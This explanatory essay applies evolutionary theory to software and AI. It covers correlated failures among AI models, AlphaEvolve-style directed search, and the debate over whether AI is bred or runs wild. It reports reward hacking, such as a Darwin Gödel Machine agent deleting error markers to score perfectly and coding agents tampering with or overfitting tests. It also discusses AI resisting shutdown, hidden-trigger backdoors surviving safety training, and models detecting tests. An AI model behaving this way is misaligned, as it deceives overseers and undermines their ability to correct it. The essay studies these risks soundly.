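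### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI has made extra versions cheap, which removes much of the cost objection. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five AI coding agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in versions from several of the agent systems.

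Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three versions, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. About 68% of groups never failed.

These averages overstate the power of voting. One bad version accounts for over half of all the single-version failures, and two better partners easily outvote it. Another 27 of the 48 versions never failed on their own. Any group with at least two of these cannot fail, and such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 that never failed. Voting removed mistakes peculiar to one version but not those that most of the group shared, so the worst groups still failed 419 times, about as often as many of the single versions with the circle mistake.

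Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five AI-written solutions raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, voting gave only 24% of the possible gain. Asking for unconventional solutions made hardly any difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, where a backup would be most useful.

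### Errors that AI models share

The same question arises when people consult several AI models or use one to check another. Suppose $N$ forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is $\rho$. Averaging their forecasts then reduces random error as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Without correlation, ten forecasters are worth ten, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. Two recent studies measured $\rho$ for AI forecasters:

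| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | Worth how many independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three people | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

The first row comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), in which a market of ten agents running the same model answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than one agent alone (70.2%). The second row uses the average correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared models from three companies on 568 questions and cites earlier research for the human range. The rows cover different kinds of error on different questions, so they don't show that models from three companies are more alike than copies of one model.

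The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one test, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more, as the family trees of models would suggest. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed.

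Random choice is a weak baseline for judging agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the same two tests with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder and some wrong answers to be more plausible than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

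That does not prove the models are independent, because the analysis has to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions they miss just look hard, so a blind spot is harder to detect the more widely it is shared. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated. The similarity among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which correctly answered questions that OpenAI's models had missed.

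When all the models someone relies on get a question wrong, they have failed together whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. Adding a differently trained model may help if the others share a blind spot because of common ancestry or training data, but it probably won't if the question is simply hard.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose models that fail differently. For each pair among 38 models, they measured shared mistakes on ten tests, using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They then compared the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. They first measured similarity of meaning, which was high for every pair (0.61 to 0.84, where 1 means the same). They also measured how much a compression program gained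 by compressing two models' answers together, after adjusting for how often each character appears. A large gain means the texts share patterns.

Similarity of meaning alone did little to predict whether two models would make the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers was 0.14 both for the pairs closest in meaning and for those furthest apart. Shared patterns were a better predictor. Agreement fell from 0.17 among the most similar pairs to 0.09 among the least similar, so even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance predicts. The result also suggests that models can give similar-sounding answers and still fail on different questions.

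Shared errors also matter in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen AI model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent. Some of those rejected may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be unfair. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the few applicants it ranked highest could choose among many offers.

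*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes that developers should limit the chance that every model fails the same person, instead of limiting each model's average error. In some cases, retraining on the same data hardly lowers that chance, and developers need more data to lower it further.

### An ecology for the internet

Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet*, want to reverse the trend toward uniform software. Most devices on the internet run one of a few operating systems, so a newly discovered flaw can expose millions of them at once. The team, which includes both computer scientists and ecologists, looks to living systems for remedies and begins by matching the parts of the two:

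| Biology | Internet |
|---|---|
| DNA | Protocol specifications and file formats |
| Genes | Software modules and reusable code |
| Virus | Malware |
| Cell | A single device |
| Organism | A whole service, such as Google |
| Population | Similar devices, including software monocultures |

Madhavapeddy and colleagues propose keeping protocols, the rules for the messages that computers exchange, fixed while automatically varying the software behind them. AI models would read the written specifications and make small changes to each device's code. Two web servers could still communicate but would no longer contain the same flaws. The devices would try the changes inside sandboxes, which limit what code can reach, and saved snapshots would let them undo a bad one. Measurements across the network would show which changes worked.

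This doesn't fit the table very well, because DNA mutates in organisms, but its counterpart here is the one thing that must stay the same. The team calls the mapping illustrative, and the proposal doesn't depend on it.

The proposal is untested. Sandboxes, snapshots and AI-written patches all exist, but the paper reports no experiment that combines them or measures whether the result resists attack. The experiments on AI-written programs suggest caution, because versions written from one specification share mistakes, especially if one model writes them all. The proposal looks more promising against attacks that depend on incidental details, such as where a program keeps its data in memory. Random variation can change those details even if every version misunderstands the specification in the same way.

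The team's other idea is a thought experiment about an immune system. Each device would run an "antibotty", a cross between an antibody and a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), that scans nearby devices for malware and weaknesses. If it found an infected neighbor, it could cut that device off from the network, or break in through the same flaw an attacker would use and repair it. An antibotty might reach a vulnerable device before an attacker does, because it checks only a few neighbors while the attacker has to search huge ranges of addresses. Varied software would make a neighborhood safer, since at least one device would be more likely to notice a given problem.

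Madhavapeddy and colleagues acknowledge that antibotties could become a threat themselves. A device can't easily distinguish a neighboring light bulb from a pacemaker, and disconnecting the pacemaker could kill someone. Any attacker who hears an alert about a weakness also learns how to exploit it. Malware might also trick the AI models into writing changes that open new security holes.

The team's safeguards include sealed alerts that only trusted devices can read and a hierarchy of controllers to coordinate the antibotties. Error seems at least as dangerous as attack. CrowdStrike's Falcon was also a security program with deep access to the machines it protected, and it crashed them without any attacker being involved. Varying the antibotties' code, as the team suggests, would make them less likely to all fail at once. But the hierarchy of controllers could send the same mistaken order to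 every device below it.

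## How fast software adapts when its changes are directed

CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file after 78 minutes because engineers could find the mistake and correct it on purpose. A bacterial population exposed to a new antibiotic can't correct itself this way. It recovers only if a few resistant cells already exist, or arise by mutation, and outgrow the rest. In the Price equation, this recovery falls under the first term, selection, while CrowdStrike's fix falls under the second, transmission.

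In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), MIT finance researchers Lo and Zhao used a mathematical model and simulations to work out how much faster a population adapts when its members can learn, pass on what they learned, and test altered versions of themselves. They did not measure real software.

### What it costs to behave wrongly

The model has two actions and two states of the environment, and each action succeeds in only one state. For example, copies of a trading program might bet each day on whether a market will rise or fall. People make two copies of every program that bet correctly and delete the rest. All the programs face the same market, which rises with probability $p$. Each program bets on a rise with probability $f$, and its copies inherit $f$, which Lo and Zhao call the lineage's behavior.

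On a day when the market rises, the lineage's size is multiplied by $2f$, and on a day when it falls, by $2(1-f)$. If $p$ is 0.8, ten typical days contain eight rises and two falls:

| Share of copies that bet on a rise ($f$) | Size of the lineage after ten days, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0 |

A single program does best by always betting on a rise, because it is then right 80% of the time. But if every copy in a lineage always bets on a rise, the lineage disappears the first time the market falls. The lineage grows fastest when $f$ equals $p$, although its members are right only 68% of the time. Gamblers know this result as the Kelly criterion, a rule for dividing a stake among possible outcomes.

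Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by having some other $f$. On a rising day, a lineage with the best behavior grows $p/f$ times as much as one with behavior $f$. On a falling day, it grows $(1-p)/(1-f)$ times as much. Growth compounds, so the right average is that of the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{R} = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Information theorists call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. The equality is exact because the way a lineage divides its bets works like a forecast, and the lineage grows after each outcome in proportion to the probability it gave that outcome. The number of copies per success cancels out.

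With $p = 0.8$ and $f = 0.5$, regret is $0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4$, or about 0.193 per generation. The size of the best lineage relative to this one therefore grows by about 21% per generation.

### Selection alone

Suppose the market used to rise half the time and has just started rising 80% of the time. Nearly every program still has $f = 0.5$, but one in 1,000 happens to have $f = 0.8$. In Lo and Zhao's first mechanism, Darwinian evolution, both behaviors stay fixed and selection changes how common each one is.

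The better type must go from one copy per 999 others to equal numbers, which takes about $\log 999 / 0.193$, or 36 generations. Starting from one in a million takes about 72. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. It grows without limit as the starting share shrinks, and if no program has the right behavior, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation.

Once the better type is common, the remaining regret falls quickly, because regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between the population's average behavior and the best behavior. Halving that distance cuts regret to about a quarter.

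### Inheriting what was learned

The second mechanism is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Organisms mostly don't, but a fine-tuned AI model does pass its altered weights to its descendants. In the mathematical model, learning in each generation closes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between a lineage's behavior and the best behavior.

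If $\lambda$ is 10%, the old type in the trading example goes from 0.5 to 0.53, then to 0.557, and closes half the gap within seven generations. This pace doesn't depend on how rare the better type was, or whether it existed at all, so there is no seed penalty.

Learning is not always faster in the long run, however. As the old type improves, the better type loses its advantage and selection weakens, so the population ends up adapting at the speed of learning. That beats selection alone only if

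$$\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the old type's initial regret. In the trading example, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 17.5%. With $\lambda$ at 10%, slow learners survive that selection would otherwise have replaced. But if the better type starts at one in 1,000, selection alone pulls ahead only after about 80 generations, when less than 0.03% of the gap is left either way. The condition matters for the theorem more than for anyone waiting for a population to adapt.

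### Searching among variants

In the third mechanism, agent-directed evolution, a lineage also makes several variants of itself in each generation, keeps the best and learns from there. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that searches for better programs in a similar way:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is another program that runs candidates and scores them.
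2. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt that includes earlier programs from its database.
3. Google's Gemini language models write new versions.
4. The evaluator scores them, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which programs go into later prompts.

AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which improved on an algorithm from 1969.

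In Lo and Zhao's version, each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere from zero up to a maximum $\rho$. A low $\rho$ represents a hard problem, on which even a lucky attempt makes little progress. If $U^*$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, one generation of search and learning gives

$$\text{new gap} = (1-\lambda)(1-\rho\,U^*) \times \text{old gap}$$

How much extra variants help depends on $\rho$. These are the typical shares of the gap (geometric means) left after the search step alone:

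| Most that one variant can close | 1 variant | 10 variants | 100 variants | Unlimited variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the gap | 37% | 5.3% | 0.56% | 0% |
| Half | 74% | 54% | 50.5% | 50% |
| A tenth | 95% | 90.9% | 90.1% | 90% |

More variants always help substantially on the easiest problems, but on harder ones the gain soon approaches a limit. If each variant costs money, an agent trying to save money should therefore search less on hard problems and rely on learning alone on very hard ones.

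An agent that cares only about speed should make as many variants as it can. Lo and Zhao give the example of the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By their formula, if each attempt could close at most half the gap, the agents beyond the first hundred would have added almost nothing. But the formula assumes that variants are independent, and OpenAI's agents shared their findings and built on one another's work.

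Lo and Zhao simulated all three mechanisms 200,000 times. In these runs, $p$ changed from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 already had the best behavior, $\lambda$ was 10% and a variant could close at most half the gap:

| Mechanism | Generations until 1% of the regret remains | Until 0.1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 6.2 | 9.0 |
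| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The better type is still in the minority for about 114 of the 145 Darwinian generations. Lo and Zhao prove that the three mechanisms always rank in this order if learning meets the condition on $\lambda$ and the target for remaining regret is strict enough. However, the model builds in the advantage of agent-directed over Lamarckian evolution by assuming that every variant is an improvement.

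### Who sets the score

In the model, an outside evaluator picks the best variant. In AlphaEvolve, users normally write the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use on mathematical problems, calls it the "fitness function". Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists only a starting program and an evaluator as things a customer must supply.

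The evaluator has to be automatic. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve customers, rules out scoring by a person or a language model during the search. If experts can only judge quality by eye, the guide suggests having them pick the better output in many pairs, then fitting a formula to their choices. The customer runs the evaluator, and AlphaEvolve receives only the scores.

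Setting up a directed search may take longer than running it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, work that had previously taken people months. InfoQ (2026) cautions that the performance figures in the July announcement come from Google and its customers, without independent benchmarks.

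People therefore control selection here, while AI models write most of the changes. An engineering director at the software company JetBrains told Google that engineers still "own the benchmark, review, and release decision". But engineers review only the programs that survive the search. The payments company Klarna had AlphaEvolve explore nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, and at that rate nearly all rejections have to come from the benchmark.

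### Improving toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that is wrong. Search and learning then move the lineage toward the evaluator's target instead of the best behavior, while measured performance keeps improving. The lineage approaches this target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and extra variants speed it up just as much.

In the trading example, the best behavior is 0.8 and the old type starts at 0.5, where it loses 0.193 per generation. Here is what happens if the evaluator favors some other number:

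| Evaluator's target | Growth lost per generation on reaching it | Generations for a correct lineage to go from 1 in 1,000 to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 268 |
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 156 |
| 0.97 | 0.225 | 31 |

With a target of 0.97, the lineage's behavior improves as the lineage nears 0.8, then worsens while its score continues to rise, and ends up worse than it was at the start. More search only makes the lineage pass the best behavior sooner.

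The last column shows how long real outcomes take to correct the error. In the model, the market still determines which programs people copy, so a lineage with the right behavior eventually takes over. Small errors take longest to correct because the right behavior has only a slight advantage. If every copy follows the same evaluator, no lineage has the right behavior, so selection can't correct the error. The market also can't correct it if people copy whichever program scores best on the evaluator.

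Real search systems show the same gap between measured and actual performance. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems that resemble AlphaEvolve. For programming-contest problems, they took the programs that had set new best scores on public tests and rescored them on hidden ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, improving on the public tests at the expense of the hidden ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

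Agents that rewrite their own code can also cheat. Lo and Zhao mention one, from a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, that earned a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect its errors.

Google Cloud's main defense is to make correctness a pass-or-fail condition, so that speed can't make up for a wrong answer. A stricter option is formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines it with teams of AI agents. With a proof, a program can't pass just because the tests missed an error, but someone still has to write the right specification.

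### What the model leaves out

In Lo and Zhao's model, variants always move in the right direction, but most real attempts fail. In the programming contests that Miu and colleagues studied, only about 6% of entries beat the leader. At that rate, it would take about 11 independent attempts to have an even chance of at least one improvement. The model therefore probably overestimates what a single variant achieves and underestimates the value of having many.

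Much of the effort in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded was wasted. About 30% of the lines that the AI models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Each run had 100 rounds of search, but typically only four to six edits separated the starting program from the best one. The most common edit was adjusting a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

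The model also assumes that the speed of learning, the difficulty of the problem and the evaluator stay fixed. But systems may get better at improving themselves as they improve. For instance, Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's variants, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by speeding up part of the training code. On hard problems, progress could instead slow if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

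Software that adapts in fewer generations doesn't necessarily adapt in less time. A generation with 100 variants takes little longer than one with a single variant if computers can test them all at once, but far longer if they have to test them in turn.

The best behavior also depends on how often all copies share the same outcome. In a companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate that the best $f$ rises from 0.8 to 0.88 if copies share an outcome in only half of all generations and otherwise each face their own, and to 1 if they never share one.

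### Rules that copies learn

Brennan and colleagues apply the same mathematics to AI agents that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. Suppose people reward finishing the task 80% of the time and obeying the rule 20% of the time, with the same outcome for every copy. As in the trading example, the fastest-growing lineage is the one in which 80% of copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule. If people never reward breaking a particular rule, the fastest-growing lineage never breaks it.

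A sandbox used for testing or training is often a wrong evaluator in this sense because it rewards only finished tasks. The lineage that always finishes the task does best in the sandbox but dies out the first time people reward obedience instead.

Giving an agent fixed weights for the task and the rule avoids extinction, but if the task has any weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. For example, an assistant that should never share a certain document will almost certainly share it if the request is urgent enough.

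The third option is to learn from experience. In the simplest version, if a situation has come up $n$ times and people rewarded the task on $k$ of them, the agent chooses the task with probability

$$f = \frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

After 100 occasions on which people never rewarded breaking the rule, the agent breaks it about 1% of the time. If it is then rewarded for breaking the rule in a sandbox, ten rewards raise the probability to about 10%, and 100 raise it to 50%. An agent that forgets old experience loses the habit of following the rule sooner. A built-in ban would prevent this, but experience could not correct the ban if it turned out to be a mistake.

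### Helping people as insurance

In the other companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favor AI systems that help people even though helping reduces their own reproduction. They argue that a general benefit to humanity isn't enough, because lineages that contributed nothing also share in whatever a richer human population provides. A lineage gains from helping only if people favor the systems that helped them.

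One way this could happen is through shared failures. Copies of a model run on the same weights and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all. If people mainly restart the copies that were useful to them, helping works like insurance. It costs a little in normal times and pays off after a failure. When people offer only this kind of rescue, the share of copies that selection favors for helping is

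$$\frac{u}{c} - (1-u)\,\frac{(1-s) + h}{2s-1}$$

and zero if the result is negative. Here $u$ is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and $c$ is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. People restart a helpful copy with probability $s$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$. The last quantity, $h$, is the lineage's ability to restart itself, compared with people's ability to restart it.

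Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations, helping carries a 5% penalty and $s$ is 90%. If the lineage can't restart itself at all ($h = 0$), selection favors having about 28% of copies help. That share falls to 3% when $h$ is 0.2 and to zero when $h$ is about 0.23. It also falls when people judge less accurately. Even with $h$ at zero, selection favors no helping once $s$ drops below about 78%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real AI systems.

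People may also stop rewarding AI systems that help them. Working out which systems are useful takes effort, and people who leave it to others still get much of the benefit. In the model, if everyone shares the benefit equally, selection among people favors those who don't make the effort, and once nobody makes it, helping no longer gives AI lineages an advantage.

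## Whether AI models are bred by people or could run wild

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favors AI systems that help people only if people reliably reward the helpful ones. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to reward other things. The argument has two premises:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures.

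If both are true, the most influential AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) will probably be selfish.

To support the second premise, Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agents never to break the law and a rival telling its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they usually perform better, and other companies copy them. Agents that are hard to switch off also have an advantage. A company will probably shut down a system it can easily do without rather than one it has built into its daily operations.

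People make all these choices, but Hendrycks still counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection already, because managers under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. I don't find this convincing as it stands, because the result depends on which traits competition rewards. Competition also forces dairy farmers to breed cows that give more milk, but cows have stayed docile because dangerous cows cost farmers money too.

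Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, for any behavior that spreads an agent's information at others' expense, with or without intent. An AI that takes over someone's job and leaves them unemployed can count as selfish. This broad definition makes the first premise easier to accept, but an AI that is selfish only in this sense would not necessarily resist being switched off.

In an appendix, Hendrycks states Lewontin's conditions more carefully, requiring inheritance "without developmental bias". Developers introduce such a bias when they retrain a model to follow rules before releasing it. This retraining belongs to the second term of the Price equation and can cancel the effect of selection.

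Whether it does depends on how often developers catch the problem. Suppose agents that cut corners leave $1+s$ copies for every copy that a rule-following agent leaves. In each round, people catch a share $d$ of the corner-cutters and retrain them to follow the rules. If $q$ is the corner-cutters' share of the population, the next round's share is

$$q' = \frac{(1+s)(1-d)\,q}{1+sq}$$

While corner-cutters are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so they die out if $(1+s)(1-d)$ is below 1. Otherwise their share settles where $q' = q$, at $\frac{(1+s)(1-d)-1}{s}$. With a 20% advantage in copying, the results are:

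| Share of corner-cutters caught each round | Their eventual share of the population |
|---|---|
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% |

Nobody has measured $s$ or $d$ for real AI agents, but the example shows how Hendrycks could be wrong about the outcome even if he is right about the direction of selection.

### The case from domestication

Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more people direct it with foresight. GPT-5 came from people deciding what to build, release and withdraw, not from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect those people to select strongly against systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, as breeders did against aggressive dogs.

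They also deny that markets must erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

Aviation is a favorable example, though, because passengers have an obvious interest in not crashing, while a company whose AI deceives regulators may profit from the deception. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI has too many uses for regulators to list every way it might fail, and that engineers understand deep-learning systems much less well than they understand aircraft.

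Breeders can also select for traits without meaning to. Darwin called this unconscious selection and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a good example, because presumably few of the users whose approval shaped it wanted a flatterer. People controlled every step of that process, which shows that a model can be fully domesticated and still turn out in a way nobody intended.

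### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry divide the possibilities into two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide which variants are copied and by what criteria. In an ecosystem scenario, variants copy themselves and nobody sets the criteria, as in Tierra. These correspond closely to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral, as a domestic animal does when it escapes and starts choosing its own mates.

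Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring even if people do breed AI models. Breeders selected animals and crops for traits such as fur color or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily people can control them. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals largely because people are smarter.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Programmers have bred chess computers for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before.

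The chess example shows that a program can be both skilled and controllable, but it is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves. Boudry and Friederich themselves say such a program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do understand their situation. Such a system could work out what its testers are looking for. It might never use that knowledge against them, but it would still be harder to test than a chess program.

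Müller and colleagues add that AI could be dangerous before it reaches human-level intelligence. Viruses and bacteria, for example, do enormous harm without any intelligence. They think the more important threshold is the complexity at which AI can evolve further complexity on its own.

### A test case: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues see some current techniques as edging toward the ecosystem scenario, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests:

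1. The system picks a parent from an archive of coding agents, which at first contains only one.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. If not, the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on the benchmark SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another, Polyglot. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and working methods. The system also did better than both a version in which the original agent made all the changes and a version that always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive.

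To see which scenario this belongs to, we can go through five properties that Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking in any AI system:

| Property | In the Darwin Gödel Machine | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One new agent per round | People, through a fixed program |
| Inheritance | The new agent keeps its parent's code, apart from the edits | People, through the same program |
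| Variation | The parent chooses and writes the edits | The agents |
| Selection | Benchmark scores and a rule for picking parents | People |
| Access to the outside world | Experiments run in a sandbox | People |

Boudry's reading therefore seems right. The agents control variation, but people set the benchmarks and wrote a rule for picking parents that the agents cannot change. Under it, an agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. The penalty for having children stops one successful family from taking over the archive, as a breeder would want.

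The table also shows a limit of Rana and Singh's list. Because the list counts benchmarks as a selection pressure, it can identify a system that evolves, but it can't distinguish breeding from running wild, which depends on who sets the selection criteria. Even when people set the criteria, they may not get the result they intended, as happened with the agent that removed its error markers.

Other systems let agents control more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which agents can edit the procedure for making improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a score for whole clades, meaning an agent together with its descendants. That score is closer to biological fitness, though people still designed it. If agents could also rewrite the benchmark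 and obtain their own computers, "people" would no longer appear in the right-hand column.

### Does it matter if there are many breeders?

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, so hobbyists, companies and criminals all select for different things. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". For example, a developer may breed a model to be docile, but a platform may then select the versions that hold users' attention, or an attacker may select those that get past filters.

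Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always happened without a common plan. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds this way. He adds that breeders with different aims select for different traits, so AI systems are less likely to all converge on one dangerous type. When someone breeds an AI for attacks, the harm comes from that person's intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs a more addictive cigarette.

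Having many breeders is different from having none, but it protects only against traits that the breeders disagree about. Developers on Hugging Face act independently, yet they mostly changed licences in the same direction. Similarly, if most users want AI that finishes tasks without asking permission, thousands of separate choices could push models towards that behaviour.

### Testing by behavior alone

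In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* published a short version of Boudry's criticisms with a reply by Müller and colleagues. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its behavior rather than its inner workings. Such testing can easily miss rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model fails disastrously on one task in a million. A company that tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

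In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people will have to select AI by its behavior and that this carries some risk, but points out that breeders have always worked this way. They bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. But breeding has also caused accidents. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A bad AI model could harm far more people than a farmer's bad potatoes, because a company can put it into millions of conversations on the day it is released. Unlike potatoes, models may also be able to tell when someone is testing them.

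### Does deception need a stake in survival?

Deception makes behavior an even less reliable guide. Müller and colleagues say that models already show skill at deceiving, and that unwanted behaviors switched on by hidden triggers in the input can survive ordinary safety training. In the July reply, they warn that deception gives AI leverage over people, which could help it gain further abilities, including copying itself.

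Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. In biology, a deceiver gains something at another's expense. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for those wings spread because the eyes fool birds. A language model isn't copied more for fooling the person it is talking to. It produces deceptive text because it learned from human writing, just as it will declare its love if someone puts it in a romance. Boudry adds that deception currently lowers a model's fitness, since companies retrain models when they notice it.

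Boudry draws here on the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that selection acts on different things in machine learning and in nature. An organism must survive to reproduce, so evolution shapes everything about it around survival. In machine learning, selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. It keeps whatever performs well on the task, and no step rewards a system for keeping itself running. Even a failed intermediate version is useful because it shows which way to adjust the parameters, whereas an organism that dies young contributes nothing.

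Drexler limits the claim to what happens by default. People could still build systems that pursue survival, and models can imitate human survival-seeking from their training data. He worries most about selection for AI that pleases people, which could weaken people's judgment and independence even if no AI had desires of its own.

Selection also acts on whole systems to some extent, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o. Hendrycks suggests that people will be more reluctant to delete an AI that pleads not to be switched off or that imitates a dead relative. But companies rarely retire whole models, while training adjusts parameters many thousands of times, so selection among whole systems has had few generations to work.

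Deceptive behavior can spread even when no system has a stake in its own survival. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* treats training as selection among patterns of thought inside a single model. Its example is a coding agent that earns reward for each test its program passes. If the agent tampers with a test to make it pass and nobody notices, training strengthens whatever pattern of thought led to the tampering. This fits Drexler's description of where selection acts, but it undermines Boudry's conclusion, because the pattern has something like the moth's feedback loop even though the model does not.

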